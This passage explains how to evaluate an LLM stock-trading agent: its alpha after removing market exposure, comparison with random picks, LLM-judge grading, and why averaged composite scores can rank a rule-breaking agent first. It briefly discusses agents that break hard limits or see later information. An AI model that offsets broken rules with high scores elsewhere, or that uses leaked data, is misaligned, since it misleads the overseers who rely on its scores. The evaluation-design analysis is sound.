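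In the corrected run, the agent earns 15 percentage points more than Treasury bills, with a volatility of 15%. Its Sharpe ratio is 1.0, with a 95% interval from about -1 to 3.

The evaluator then removes the market exposure. The market returned 12 percentage points more than Treasury bills, its volatility was 12%, and the agent's beta was 1.1. Exposure therefore accounts for 13.2 percentage points of the agent's excess return and alpha for 1.8. The volatility that the market doesn't explain is √(15² - 13.2²) = 7.1%, which is also the standard error of alpha over one year. The 95% interval for alpha runs from -12% to 16%, so the agent's true alpha could be positive, negative or zero.

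The evaluator compares the agent's choices with 1,000 sets of random picks, as in Wang's benchmark. The agent's choices do better than 71% of the random sets. An agent without skill would do at least that well 29% of the time, so this is not good evidence of skill either.

The evaluator judges this year's performance without text grades, because the returns are already known. Text grades can help when the developer wants to start a new version on Monday and has only its first 200 decisions. Three LLM judges grade the rationales, and the evaluator keeps only the dimensions on which they agree, for example those that reach ValueBlindBench's threshold of 0.4 for weighted kappa. If the judges disagree about position limits, a program checks those instead. The evaluator uses the grades to choose which decisions a person should review before any money is at stake. Once the returns arrive, the evaluator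 can check whether the grades predicted them and stop using the grades if they did not.

The agent has passed its rule checks but has not shown that it can choose stocks. An investor could have earned most of its return from an index fund, and so has little reason yet to pay for it. There is also no proof that the agent lacks skill, and a longer test on a paper account would cost little.

### Why one average hides failures

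Averaging these results into a single score lets an agent offset broken rules with high scores elsewhere. Suppose agent A gets 0 out of 100 for obeying rules, 90 for returns and 96 for its rationales, while agent B gets 60 for each. A's average is 62 and B's is 60, so the agent that ignores its limits ranks first. Giving rules more weight would reverse this particular order, but an agent with higher returns could still make up for its violations.

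In CLQT's live test, for example, the solo version of MiniMax M3 had a composite score of 41.8, compared with 29.1 for its committee version, although only the solo version failed to deliver a decision in 8 of 18 rounds. Its better scores on other dimensions outweighed this failure. Because the composite consists of percentile ranks, an agent's composite score can also change when another agent joins the test.

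Some measures avoid this by making basic requirements conditions that must be met. Tian and colleagues score each of four validity checks 0 or 1 and multiply the scores, so one failure makes the result 0. In Zhao and colleagues' rule score, obeying soft preferences can't make up for breaking hard limits. A buyer who needs a ranking of trading agents can do the same by excluding agents that broke a rule or saw later information and ranking the rest by alpha with its interval.
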